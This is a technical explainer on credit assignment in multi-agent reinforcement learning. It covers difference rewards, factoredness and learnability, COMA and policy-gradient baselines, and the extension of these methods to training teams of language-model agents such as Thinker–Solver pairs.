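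The degree of factoredness also ignores the size of the changes. A reward that agrees with G on nine trivial changes and disagrees on one disastrous change still scores 90%.

### Plotting a reward before training

Agogino and Tumer used the two measures to compare rewards for 30 simulated rovers exploring a plane. Each point of interest adds V/δ to G, where V is the point's value and δ is the squared distance to the closest rover, with a minimum of 25. Other rovers' observations of the same point add nothing, so the rovers should spread out. Each rover has eight sensors, two for each of the four quadrants around it. One measures how near and valuable the points of interest are, and the other measures how near the other rovers are. A small neural network turns these readings into a movement, and the simulator adds 10% noise to it.

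The comparison included four rewards:

- The team reward.
- A selfish reward, which is what G would be if the rover were alone.
- The difference reward.
- The difference reward calculated from only the part of the world the rover can observe.

The selfish reward can favour a choice that does not raise G. Suppose one rover is already at a point worth 10 and adds 10/25 = 0.4 to G. Under the selfish reward, a second rover would also earn 0.4 by going there, but G would not change. At an unobserved point worth 3, it would earn 0.12 and raise G by 0.12. The difference reward is 0 for the first choice and 0.12 for the second, so it favours the choice that raises G.

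To make the plots, Agogino and Tumer let the rovers move at random, recorded the states they passed through, and sampled both measures at each state. They placed each state on a plane, further right the closer the rover was to points of interest and higher the closer it was to other rovers. They divided the plane into squares and averaged each measure within each square. In the factoredness plot, a plus sign means that the reward agrees with G more often than it would by chance, and a minus sign means less often. In the learnability plot, a plus sign means that the rover's action affects its reward more than the other rovers' actions do.

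States from random movement could be misleading, as the channel example shows. Agogino and Tumer also tried recording states during learning, but found little difference for the rovers.

The first map had 15 points worth 3 on one side and a single point worth 10 on the other. On this map, the selfish reward had low factoredness and disagreed with G more often than not across much of one region. The team reward was hard to learn from except close to points of interest. The difference reward with limited sight was much more factored than the selfish reward. It was also more learnable than the full difference reward, which makes sense because rovers that are out of sight cannot add noise to it. But a rover may receive credit for a point that an unseen rover already covers.

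Agogino and Tumer then trained rovers on this map and on a harder one, where 100 points of equal value moved to new random positions in every episode. *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008) reports that on the harder map, using the plots to identify good rewards was about a hundred times faster than running full simulations. The plots save time only in choosing the reward, since the rovers still have to learn from it afterwards.

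Later training results are consistent with the weakness of the team reward seen in the plots. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues (2016) trained similar rovers with several rewards. Judging from their figures, the exact difference reward outperformed the team reward by about 40% with ten rovers and 89% with a hundred.

### A reward that was almost right

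A small mistake in a WLU can make it reward harm. Wolpert and Tumer built a version of the bar problem in 1999 to demonstrate this. Each leader has two followers, who always attend on the night their leader picks. A group adds R_abc to G, where a is the leader's night and b and c are the followers' nights. In practice, all three nights are the same, but the designer still needs values for unequal combinations because clamping only part of a group produces them.

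Suppose there are two nights, 0 and 1, with R_111 = 1 and R_000 = 0, so each leader should pick night 1. A leader's effect set contains the leader and both followers. If the designer clamps all three to night 0, the leader's WLU is correctly 1 for picking night 1 and 0 for picking night 0.

Now suppose the designer thinks that leader 1 affects leader 2's followers instead of its own. Leader 2's group is attending on night 0, and leader 1 picks night 1. Clamping leader 1 and the wrong followers to night 0 changes the first group from 111 to 011 and leaves the second at 000. Wolpert and Tumer calculate leader 1's reward as

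(R_111 + R_000) − (R_011 + R_000) = 1 − R_011.

If R_011 is 3, this reward is −2, while picking night 0 gives 0, so leader 1 picks night 0. It would do the same if leader 2 picked night 1, because switching from night 0 to night 1 always changes its reward by 1 − R_011. If the designer makes the same mistake for leader 2, both groups end up on night 0, and G is 0 instead of 2.

The mistake leaves leader 1's own followers unclamped, so the subtracted term still depends on leader 1's choice. The value of R_011 determines what the leader learns, even though it describes a leader on night 0 with followers on night 1, which never happens. If R_100 is 1, leader 1's reward doesn't depend on leader 2. That makes the reward perfectly learnable, but its degree of factoredness is 0, so the clear signal only makes the leader learn the wrong night faster. The team reward would be noisier but favour night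 1.

Wolpert and Tumer ran the experiment with seven nights and chose the values of R so that leaders whose effect sets left out their followers would drive G to its minimum. When the designer guessed the effect sets at random, the leaders did only slightly better than this worst case, and G fell further as they learned.

The repair used only attendance records. After 500 weeks, a program found, for each agent, the two others whose attendance correlated most with its own, and put them in that agent's effect set. G jumped and soon reached its maximum. In a second set of runs, with random values of R, the program corrected the sets after 2,000 weeks. G dipped briefly and then rose to its best value, whereas without the correction it stayed where it was.

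This repair was easy because the followers copied their leaders exactly and the program was set to look for two agents. Correlation also doesn't show who influences whom, so the program gave followers an effect set that included their leader. That did no harm here, because a follower's own pick had no effect. Since clamping more than the effect set keeps a WLU factored, a designer who is unsure of the effect set should clamp too much rather than too little.

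*Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) also estimates which agents affect which, and combines the resulting graph with the agents' local rewards. The estimate relies on each agent identifying its neighbours from its own observations, a condition the paper describes as difficult to satisfy in practice. The method may also fail when what happens next depends more on the agents' states than on their actions.

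### Learning an estimate of G

Even with the right effect set, agents may not know the formula for G or what the other agents are doing. Yliniemi and colleagues write that a simple approximation of the difference reward often does much better than the team reward, as long as it removes much of the noise.

Colby and colleagues had each agent learn its own estimate of G. After each round, the agents received the value of G but no information about one another's actions. In a bar problem with 1,000 agents and ten nights, each agent kept a running average of G for every night it could attend. Its reward was the latest G minus its average for one default night. Each rover used a neural network to predict G from its own sensor readings and movement, and subtracted the prediction for a default state and movement.

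| Problem | Compared with the team reward | Compared with the exact difference reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bar, 1,000 agents | almost 10 times as good | nearly the same, but slower to learn |
| 10 rovers | 23% better | 88% as good |
| 100 rovers | 49% better | 79% as good |

A control program trained in simulation also worked on five real robots, with people standing in for points of interest. The robots observed nine of ten people in one trial and all ten in the next.

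Colby and colleagues tested a million random states and found that the rovers' estimates moved in the same direction as G 94% of the time with ten rovers and 78% with a hundred. They describe this agreement as strongly correlated with performance, but two group sizes are too few to establish a correlation.

The percentages also describe the estimate of G, not the reward. The subtracted value is for a default action, so while the estimate stays fixed, the reward is a difference utility and is factored. That value doesn't depend on what the other agents do in the current round, so subtracting it cannot remove the noise they cause in that round. The improvement over the team reward probably comes from subtracting a running estimate as G drifts with the other agents' learning, which makes rewards from early and late rounds easier to compare.

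### Good predictions, wrong credit

*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compares exact and learned estimates of counterfactual credit. Eight agents, a mix of hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, fight a simulated fire that spreads randomly. The simulator can return to any moment and replay it with the same random events. To calculate an agent's difference reward, it replays one step without that agent's firefighting and measures how much more burns.

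The learned alternative uses a "critic", a neural network that predicts the team's future reward for each action an agent could take. The agent's credit is its AU, calculated from these predictions instead of true values of G. The table gives burn scores, which measure how long the land burned, for eight training runs with each reward.

| Reward | Burn score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
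| Number of cells treated in or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Exact difference reward | 20.9% |
| Credit from a learned critic | 27.0% |

The count of treated cells is a useful reward that is only partly factored. Two agents that treat the same cell both receive credit, and so does an agent whose work near the fire saves nothing. The count still beat the team reward in all eight pairs of runs. The exact difference reward was also not fully factored for the fire as a whole, because it covered only one step and gave no credit for spread that a cleared strip would block later, but it beat the other rewards in every pair.

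The four critics that Moghaddasi examined gave individual actions credit that was 9 to 42 times too large, even though they explained 91% to 95% of the variance in the team's returns. For example, suppose returns have a standard deviation of 10 and a critic's typical error is 3. The critic explains 91% of the variance, but if an agent's choice changes the return by only 0.3, the error is ten times as large as the effect.

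The critics also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as they had before any training. In many of the moments that Moghaddasi replayed, all 20 actions led to the same return every time, but the critics still gave some of them more credit than others. A technical limit on the networks' outputs had stopped half of the critic-trained agents from learning, but removing it didn't help, and the critic-trained agents still did worse than agents with the team reward.

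Exact calculations of the difference reward also need care, because the replay each step is compared with should use the same random events. In an earlier version of the simulator, Moghaddasi used different random events in the replay. The variance of the difference reward became 934 times larger, and 47% of the values were negative, even though firefighting can never make this simulated fire worse.

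### Noise from other agents' experiments

While agents are learning, they take some actions at random, and the other agents adapt to those actions. Suppose 1,000 agents share a larger channel with G = x(100 − x), where x is the number of senders, so G is highest when 50 agents send. Each agent acts at random 10% of the time, and half of its random actions are to send. Even if no agent sends on purpose, about 50 send in each round. Any further sending would lower G on average, so the agents learn to stay silent. When the designer turns off the random actions after training, nobody sends, and G drops from about 2,450 to 0.

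The exact difference reward does not prevent this, because it correctly measures an agent's effect in a system where the others are experimenting. HolmesParker, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *CLEAN Rewards to Improve Coordination by Removing Exploratory Action Noise*, proposed that agents experiment only in calculations. In the system itself, every agent takes the action it currently considers best. It then calculates

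C_i = G(c_i, z_-i) − G(c_i′, z_-i),

where c_i is a randomly chosen action to evaluate and c_i′ is a default action. The second term does not depend on c_i, so this is a difference utility for the imagined action.

In *Counterfactual Exploration for Improving Multiagent Learning*, Colby, Kharaghani and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the problem by training agents that acted at random 10% of the time and then freezing what they had learned. The group performed best when about 10% of its members still acted at random, and worse when none did. Colby and colleagues also replaced the exact values of G in the CLEAN formula with each agent's own estimates, so the agents would not need to know the formula for G.

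In one test, 1,000 agents each chose a whole number, and G depended on the total x:

G = x·exp(−(x − 200)²/400²).

This value is highest, at about 310, when x is 400. When agents had 15 numbers to choose from, those with estimated CLEAN rewards performed 94% as well as those with exact CLEAN rewards and clearly better than those with the difference reward. With only ten numbers, they performed 75% as well as agents with exact CLEAN rewards and 78% as well as agents with the difference reward.

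The order may have changed because of how G depends on the total. When 10% of the agents experiment, 100 agents choose at random. With 15 numbers to choose from, they add about 700 to the total, so G is only about 150 even if everyone else chooses zero. With ten numbers, they add about 450, and G can still be about 300. The experiments then do little harm, so errors in the estimates matter more.

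Estimated CLEAN rewards sometimes did better than exact ones. With exact rewards, many agents may switch in the same round and lower G, as the eight agents did when they joined the channel together. Colby and colleagues explain that errors in the estimates differ from agent to agent, so fewer agents switch at once. With the measuring devices described earlier, estimated CLEAN rewards beat both the team reward and the difference reward in groups of 100 to 5,000 agents.

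The estimates have a weakness similar to the wildfire critics'. An agent that always takes its best action observes G only for that action, so its estimates for other actions may be out of date. Like the difference reward, CLEAN rewards are also weak on tasks that need several agents at once. For such tasks, the exploration rewards in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* credit each agent for what it adds to its teammates' exploration.

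## Do the conditions carry over to agents that act over many steps?

When agents act many times in a row, what one agent does now can change what the others do later. Suppose two robots work on either side of a gate. In the first step, robot 1 can open the gate, which gives it a reward of -1. In the second step, robot 2 goes through and receives a reward of 10 if the gate is open, and receives nothing if it is closed. G is the sum of the rewards over both steps, so G is 9 if robot 1 opens the gate and 0 if it doesn't.

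A selfish robot 1 would keep the gate closed, because opening it lowers robot 1's own reward and the 10 goes to robot 2. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) study moves like opening the gate, which earn no reward themselves but let another agent earn one. They prove that in some environments, sharing rewards with a larger team makes an agent more likely to be rewarded for such a move. But large teams also bring back the learnability problem of the team reward, because the shared reward depends so little on any one agent's action that smaller teams can do better.

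### Clamping a history or running it again

In the gate example, suppose robot 1 has opened the gate. A difference reward subtracts a term from G, and the designer can calculate that term in at least three ways.

| What the designer subtracts from G | Subtracted value | Robot 1's reward for opening |
|---|---|---|
| G for the recorded history, with only robot 1's action overwritten | 10 | −1 |
| G for the recorded history, with both robots' actions overwritten | 0 | 9 |
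| G for a new run in which robot 1 does nothing | 0 | 9 |

If robot 1 leaves the gate closed, its reward is 0 in all three rows. In the first row, the overwritten history still contains the 10 that robot 2 collected, although nobody opened the gate in it. Robot 1 gets no credit for the 10 and learns to keep the gate closed, so this reward is not factored. The second row uses a WLU that clamps robot 1's whole effect set, and the third uses a re-run. Both rewards are factored because robot 1's choice cannot change the subtracted value.

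Wolpert and Lawson avoid re-runs by using a correction that is exact for linear processes. For smooth nonlinear processes, they approximate it from the slopes of the process. In a nonlinear test with 50 agents and three actions each, agents with the team reward had an average intelligence of about 0.67, which is what random choice would give. Agents with the corrected reward did much better.

In the simulations where the less factored utilities did better, the agents could observe only 75% of the final state. If the designer applies this restriction only to the subtracted term, the utility stays factored, but the two terms no longer match well, so less noise cancels. Applying it to both terms lowered factoredness to about 90% but removed more of the noise.

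An agent's own later actions raise a similar problem. Agogino and Tumer's *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems* treats each state that a single agent can visit as a separate learner that chooses the agent's action there. Removing one learner's action ends the run at that point. The difference utility subtracts the rewards of this shortened run from those of the full run, so the earlier rewards cancel and the sum of all later rewards remains. Many reinforcement learners already use this sum, called the return.

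If a learner's utility leaves out everything after its own step, only the immediate reward remains. This utility is very learnable but not factored, since for a learner at the gate it would count only the immediate loss from opening it. If the learner instead adds an estimate of later rewards, the result is Q-learning. Agogino and Tumer left the case of many agents and many steps to later work, because removing one agent doesn't end the rewards that the others produce.

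### Why the subtracted term cancels on average

Many deep-learning methods for this harder case use policy gradients. An agent's policy π_i(a | h) is the probability that it takes action a after observing the history h. These probabilities depend on adjustable numbers θ, such as the weights of a neural network. The agent adjusts θ to make actions that led to high returns more likely. For one step, the average direction of the adjustment is

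E[Q(s, z) ∇ log π_i(z_i | h)],

where s is the state of the world and z is the joint action. Q(s, z) is the expected return from this step onward if everyone follows their current policies afterwards. The gradient ∇ log π_i is the direction in which θ must move to make the chosen action more likely.

Now subtract from Q a baseline b, which may depend on the state and the other agents' current actions but not on agent i's. For a fixed state and fixed actions of the others, the baseline contributes

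Σ π_i(a | h) b ∇ log π_i(a | h) = b Σ ∇π_i(a | h) = b ∇ Σ π_i(a | h) = b ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over agent i's actions. The first equality holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π. The probabilities always add up to 1, so changing θ cannot change their sum. The baseline therefore contributes nothing on average, however the designer chooses it.

The team reward and a difference reward with such a baseline thus move the policy in the same average direction, and differ only in how much the individual adjustments vary around this average. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that poor credit assignment in policy-gradient methods takes the form of high variance, which corresponds to low learnability in the earlier work.

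In the channel example, suppose an agent sends with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) and θ is 0, so it sends half of the time. Then ∇ log π is +½ for sending and −½ for silence. If four others send, the team reward is 25 when the agent sends and 24 when it is silent. Learning from the team reward therefore changes θ by 25 × ½ = 12.5 after sending and by 24 × (−½) = −12 after silence, for an average of 0.25. Learning from AU changes θ by 0.25 in both cases.

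The next table assumes that each of the 11 other agents also sends half of the time.

| Reward | Average adjustment | Variance of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | −0.5 | 117 |
| Team reward minus its average of 21 | −0.5 | 6.9 |
| WLU, clamp to silence | −0.5 | 1.6 |
| AU | −0.5 | 0.7 |

Subtracting the average return is standard practice even with a single agent, so the second row is the fair comparison for AU, which has a tenth of that row's variance.

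The cancellation can fail in several ways:

- If a teammate sees the agent's action before acting in the same step, a baseline that uses the teammate's action depends indirectly on the agent's own.
- If the designer also multiplies the reward by a factor that varies with the others' actions, the average direction can change, even though the reward is still factored.
- If the agent replaces Q with an estimate, errors that favour one action over another change the direction. Errors in the baseline alone affect only the variance.
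- If the baseline includes rewards from later steps, the agent's current action may affect them.

### COMA

*Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to battles in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only that unit's surroundings. All the agents received the same reward, based mainly on the damage they inflicted and suffered.

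Their method, COMA, trains a critic that sees the whole state and everyone's actions and estimates Q. Each agent learns from the advantage

A_i(s, z) = Q(s, z) − Σ π_i(a | h) Q(s, (a, z_-i)).

This is an AU with Q in place of G. It doesn't need a simulator or a default action, and the agents no longer need the critic after training. To keep the critic manageable, Foerster and colleagues give the critic the other agents' actions as input and have it output one value for each action of the agent being evaluated, instead of one for every joint action.

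In the gate example, Q is 9 for opening the gate and 0 for leaving it closed. If robot 1 opens it half the time, its advantage is +4.5 for opening and −4.5 for leaving it closed. Q includes robot 2's reaction, so COMA compares the expected returns of re-runs that differ in robot 1's current action. COMA also avoids the self-consistency problem that Wolpert and Tumer found with AU, because the baseline's average contribution to the gradient is always zero, even though the baseline changes whenever the policy does.

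The table gives average win percentages over 35 training runs. The second column shows results for a version of COMA that subtracts the same baseline for every agent.

| Units on each side | Same baseline for all | COMA | Simple hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 83 | 87 | 35 |
| 5 marines | 71 | 81 | 66 |
| 5 wraiths | 76 | 82 | 70 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 39 | 47 | 63 |

COMA's baseline added 4 to 10 percentage points, though the difference with three marines is within the margin of error. In the mixed battle, the hand-written rule won more often than COMA.

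### Subtracting at every step

COMA's critic is hard to train because its targets change as the policies and its own estimates change. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) therefore calculates an AU from the immediate reward at each step and adds these up over the rest of the run. When the reward function is unknown, a network can learn it by ordinary regression.

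The experiments used small grids, where agents had to spread out over landmarks or pursue a moving prey. With the true reward function, the agents learned good policies in teams of every size tested. With a learned reward function, they did worse in larger teams on the landmark task but still beat COMA. With five or eight agents pursuing the prey, COMA did worse than agents that learned independently from the team reward.

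Castellini and colleagues also offer a proof that their subtracted terms cancel on average, but it has a gap. They treat the whole sum as independent of the agent's current action, although it includes rewards in later states, which that action can affect.

In the gate example, robot 1's AU in the first step is −½ for opening the gate and +½ for leaving it closed. Its action in the second step makes no difference, so its AU in that step is 10 − 10 = 0 if the gate is open. The total of these rewards leads robot 1 to keep the gate closed. In the grid tasks, a move toward a target usually helps both immediately and later, which may be why the method worked well there.

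Li, Xie and Lu (2022), in *Difference Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, show that subtracting only the current step's average leaves the gradient unchanged, while also subtracting averages for later steps generally shifts it. Their compromise subtracts less from later steps. From step t onward, the agent's return is

Σ γ^l (r_{t+l} − β^{l+1} r̄_{i,t+l}),

where r is the team's reward at a step, r̄_i is its average over agent i's actions, and l counts steps from zero. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. Setting β to 0 gives the return under the team reward, and setting it to 1 gives the return that Castellini and colleagues use.

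With γ = 1, opening the gate has an advantage of 9 − 10β² over leaving it closed, which is positive only when β is below about 0.95. The best β therefore depends on how much an agent's action matters later, which the designer may not know. Li and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed other ways of estimating advantages in several kinds of task. They also equate the return at β = 1 with COMA's advantage, but COMA averages only over the agent's current action, and in the gate example the two have opposite signs.

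A small shift in the gradient can still be worth accepting, as the success of the one-step difference reward in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation suggests.

### How much variance the other agents add

Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, calculated how much the other agents' actions add to the variance of an agent's gradient estimate. They compare an estimate that uses Q for the joint action with one that averages out the others' actions. For n agents, the extra variance is at most

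(n − 1)(εB)²/(1 − γ²).

Here ε is the most that any agent's action can change the expected return compared with its average action, with the others' actions fixed. B is the greatest length of ∇ log π_i. The proof takes the agents one at a time and splits the advantage of a joint action into the amounts that each agent's action adds. These amounts are uncorrelated, so their variances add, as in the earlier example with 100 independent contributions.

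With COMA's baseline, the limit is (ε_i B)²/(1 − γ²), where ε_i is the value of ε for agent i alone. The limit no longer grows with the number of agents, but it can still be large if one agent's action can make up for all the other agents' mistakes.

AU is not the best baseline for policy gradients, because another baseline can give lower variance. Suppose an agent on the channel sends 90% of the time while four others send, and G is 25 if it sends and 24 if it stays silent. Then ∇ log π is 0.1 for sending and −0.9 for silence. AU subtracts 24.9 from G, so the adjustments are 0.01 after sending and 0.81 after silence. If the designer subtracts 24.1 instead, the adjustment is 0.09 after either action, so the average is the same and the variance is zero.

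Kuba and colleagues show that, in general, the best baseline weights each action's Q by the action's probability times the squared length of its ∇ log π. This gives rare actions more weight than AU does and, in their example with three actions, reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673. The earlier result that AU is the most learnable difference utility was about the variance of the reward itself, but a policy gradient multiplies the reward by ∇ log π.

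The new baseline improved both COMA and MAPPO, a method that limits how far each update can change a policy. With MAPPO, it reduced the spread in the gradient's length by two-thirds in one StarCraft battle but by only 3% for a simulated hopping robot controlled by three agents.

### COMA's successors in 2025 and 2026

COMA soon fell behind the best methods, and Li and colleagues describe a large gap on a harder set of StarCraft battles. MAPPO did well on those battles, even though it usually gives every agent the same advantage, calculated from the team reward and a shared baseline, as in the second row of the variance table.

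*Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) still describes MAPPO as a strong baseline, but criticises its shared advantage for ignoring each agent's own effect. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes slow learning in MAPPO to noise from the other agents. Researchers are therefore still working on how to assign individual credit, the problem COMA addressed, even though MAPPO overtook COMA without doing so.

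A likely reason is that individual credit requires very accurate estimates, which the critics in the wildfire simulation did not provide. One way to limit the effect of inaccurate estimates is to use the learned estimate only in the baseline. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trains a separate baseline network. Its inputs are every agent's observation and the other agents' actions, but not the action of the agent being evaluated, so errors in the baseline cannot bias the gradient.

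### Factoredness and learnability in StarCraft

Another family of methods, value factorisation, gives each agent a value function Q_i that depends only on its own observations and action, and combines these into an estimate of the team's value. VDN adds the individual values, while QMIX combines them with a network whose output never falls when one of them rises.

*Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Van Stralen and colleagues, 2022) uses the two conditions to explain the weaknesses of such methods. It describes QMIX and several related methods as highly factored but notes that they do not directly address learnability. COMA aims for both, but its critic becomes hard to learn in large teams. VDN would be perfectly learnable if the team's value were a sum of individual values, which is rarely true in complex games.

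Their own method separates the features of an agent's observations that reflect that agent's contribution from those that reflect other agents' contributions, and adjusts this separation to increase learnability. On easy StarCraft maps, it did about as well as other methods. On two hard maps with many units, it was the only method tested that succeeded. In a capture-the-flag game, learnability rose during training while factoredness fell slightly.

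These results fit the explanation, but part of the improvement may come from limited policy updates. Kim and colleagues' agents use the same kind of updates as MAPPO, which was left out of the comparison. Their formula for factoredness, as printed, also compares joint actions in which every agent's action may differ, so even a WLU can score below 100%.

### The best-action condition

Value factorisation relies on the Individual-Global-Max condition, which requires that when every agent takes the action that maximises its own Q_i, the resulting joint action has the highest team value. The agents can then act separately after training without losing any value.

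This condition concerns only the best joint action, not every change by one agent, as factoredness does. Suppose again that two agents choose A or B, and G is 10 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B and 0 otherwise. Let each Q_i be 1 for A and 0 for B. Both agents then choose A, which maximizes G, so the best-action condition holds. But these values are not factored. If both agents are choosing B and one switches to A, its Q_i rises from 0 to 1 while G falls from 6 to 0.

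Conversely, suppose both agents receive the team reward, which is factored, and each learns the average reward for each action. If the agents choose A only 30% of the time during training, they learn values of 3 for A and 4.2 for B. Both then choose B, and the best-action condition fails.

If factored private utilities depend only on each agent's own action, the best-action condition always holds. From any joint action, the agents can switch one by one to their best actions without lowering G. As shown earlier, however, such utilities exist only if G ranks each agent's actions in the same order whatever the others do.

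QMIX's individual values can therefore be factored for its own estimate of the team's value without being factored for the true value. In the A and B example, if A has the higher individual value, the estimate must be at least as high when only one agent chooses A as when both choose B, although the true values are 0 and 6 respectively. An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right choice. If all four joint actions are equally common in training, VDN's best-fitting sum is 6 when both agents choose A, 2 when both choose B and 4 otherwise, so both agents choose A.

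### Markov potential games

Potential games also have a version for many steps. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, define a Markov game as one in which the agents' joint action in each state determines their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. Let V_i(s; π) be agent i's expected return from state s when the agents follow the policies π. The game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ such that, for every state, every agent and every change in that agent's policy from π_i to π_i′,

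V_i(s; π_i′, π_-i) − V_i(s; π_i, π_-i) = Φ(s; π_i′, π_-i) − Φ(s; π_i, π_-i).

This is the condition for an exact potential, with policies in place of actions. Every game with a team reward satisfies it, because the team's expected return can serve as Φ.

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues proved in 2021 that independent policy gradients converge in these games. Each agent follows the gradient of its own expected return, and all agents update at the same time. If the updates are small enough, the agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium, and the number of updates needed grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. The basic result assumes exact gradients, finitely many states and actions, a separate probability for each action in each state, and a nonzero chance of starting in any state.

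The proof works because each agent's gradient is also the gradient of Φ with respect to that agent's policy, so the agents' simultaneous updates are one step uphill on Φ. Small steps prevent the kind of collision that occurred when eight agents joined the channel at once, but the equilibrium can still be poor.

A game played over many steps can fail to be a potential game even if the game in each state is one. Suppose two players each show heads or tails and receive nothing in that step. If the coins match, they move to a state where the first player receives 1 and the second receives −1. If the coins differ, they move to a state where these rewards are reversed. No action affects the immediate rewards in any of these states, so each state is a potential game with a constant potential. Over both steps, however, the players are playing matching pennies, which has no potential.

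Difference rewards can fail in the same way if the designer calculates a WLU separately at each step. The team's immediate reward is then an exact potential for the game in every state, but in the gate example, opening the gate still lowers robot 1's total reward by 1 and raises G by 9. To make the team's expected return a potential for the whole game, the designer can subtract from the team's return the expected return of a run from the same starting state without the agent. This works because the agent's actions can't change the subtracted value at any step.

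## Do they help in training teams of language-model agents?

In a team of language-model agents, one agent may write a plan, another may carry it out and a third may check the result, with each reading what the earlier agents wrote. On a maths problem, a program usually checks only the final answer, so the whole team gets a single score. COMA's average over actions requires a list of every possible action, but here each action is a whole message, so a designer can only sample alternatives.

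The simplest training method gives every agent the team reward. A common version uses GRPO, which runs the team several times on the same problem and raises the probability of the messages from runs that score above the group's average.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train pairs in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver then gives the answer. In some pairings, the Solver did better alone than with the Thinker's help, yet a shared reward would credit both equally, a problem the paper calls free-riding.

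Free-riding under a team reward is a problem of learnability, which makes it different from the tragedy of the commons. The team reward is factored, so a Thinker cannot gain by writing messages that make the team's answers worse. But if the Solver would usually find the answer anyway, the Thinker gains very little by writing better messages. In one of the trained teams, removing the Thinker's message lowered accuracy only from 77.6% to 76.0%. At those rates, the gap would equal two standard errors only after about 5,600 trials with the message and 5,600 without it.

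### Which agents share weights

Factoredness concerns what happens when one agent changes and the others stay the same, so it matters whether the agents share weights. Li and colleagues train separate weights for the Thinker and the Solver, and in one experiment the two start from different models. Deshmukh and colleagues give each agent its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed base model. In both cases, updating one agent leaves the others unchanged.

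If all roles use the same weights, an update based on the planner's messages also changes the solver. Suppose a training step would shorten both roles' messages, and shorter plans raise G by 1 while shorter solutions lower it by 3. Training on the planner's reward alone would take this step, but an update that pools both roles' rewards would correctly avoid it, because the effects sum to −2. Multiplying the planner's reward by four would keep that reward factored, but the sum would become 4 − 3 = 1, so the pooled update would take the step even though it lowers G by 2. With shared weights, the designer therefore also has to keep all the roles' rewards on the same scale.

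### Removing an agent and scoring again

CCPO, the first of two methods from Li and colleagues, gives the Thinker a reward in four steps:

1. The Thinker and Solver answer the same problem several times, four in the main experiments.
2. The Solver answers the problem the same number of times without seeing any message from the Thinker.
3. The Thinker's raw reward for each message is the score of the team's answer minus the score of one of these solo answers.
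4. The program rescales this difference, limits extreme values and compares it with the others for the same problem.

The raw reward is a WLU with "no message" as the clamp. The solo answer does not depend on the Thinker's message, so the reward is factored. It stays factored after the rescaling in step 4 if answers are either right or wrong, because a message that makes a right answer more likely still has a higher expected reward.

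CCPO does less well on learnability. GRPO already removes the effect of a problem's difficulty by comparing runs on the same problem, and the solo answers then add noise. If the team is right 70% of the time and the Solver alone 60%, the variance of the raw reward on that problem rises from 0.21 to 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45. Suppose all four team answers are right, but only two of the solo answers are. The Thinker's four messages did equally well, but the two paired with wrong solo answers get a positive signal and the other two get a negative one. The team reward alone would give no signal. Subtracting a solo score would help more in a method that compares runs on different problems.

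The Solver gets a different reward, because removing the Solver would leave no final answer to score. Its reward is a weighted average of the team's score and the score of its solo answer, with more weight on the team's score if the Thinker has helped in the past. When the Thinker adds only 1.6 percentage points, as in the team above, the weights are almost equal, so about half of the Solver's reward for an answer depends on a separate answer it gave alone.

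The table compares accuracy, in percent, after GRPO training with the team reward and with CCPO on two sets of maths problems.

| Model | MATH500, team reward | MATH500, CCPO | AMC23, team reward | AMC23, CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | 42.5 | 52.5 |

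The gains on MATH500 are consistent but small, and each figure comes from a single run. AMC23 is so short that one problem is worth 2.5 points, and CCPO solved five fewer problems there with one of the models. With another training method, GSPO, CCPO also lowered the MATH500 score of a fourth model family, OLMo 3, from 87.0% to 84.4%. CCPO had extra scored answers to learn from, so the two rewards were not compared on the same budget. The results are weak evidence for rewards based on removing an agent, perhaps partly because of noise from the solo answers.

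### Letting the agents rate one another

SEPO, the second method, replaces the solo answers with ratings. After each run, both agents rate themselves and each other on a fixed scale. The program turns the ratings into each agent's share of the credit, then subtracts the agent's average share over the runs on that problem to get b. The agent's reward is 1 + 0.2b for a right answer and −1 − 0.2b for a wrong one.

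Since b is between −1 and 1, the reward is at least 0.8 for a right answer and at most −0.8 for a wrong one, so ratings cannot give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one. But the reward is not factored, because two runs with right answers have the same G but can give an agent different rewards.

The reward can also be higher on average for the less accurate of two messages. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is (2p − 1)(1 + 0.2b). A message with p = 0.70 and b = 0 earns 0.40, while one with p = 0.69 and b = 0.3 earns 0.403. An agent that is right more than half of the time can therefore gain by attracting higher ratings, even if its accuracy falls slightly.

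Comparing answers within each group can make this worse. When every answer in a group is right, their rewards differ only because of the ratings. GRPO-style methods divide by the spread of the rewards, so they can turn these small differences into a full-sized training signal.

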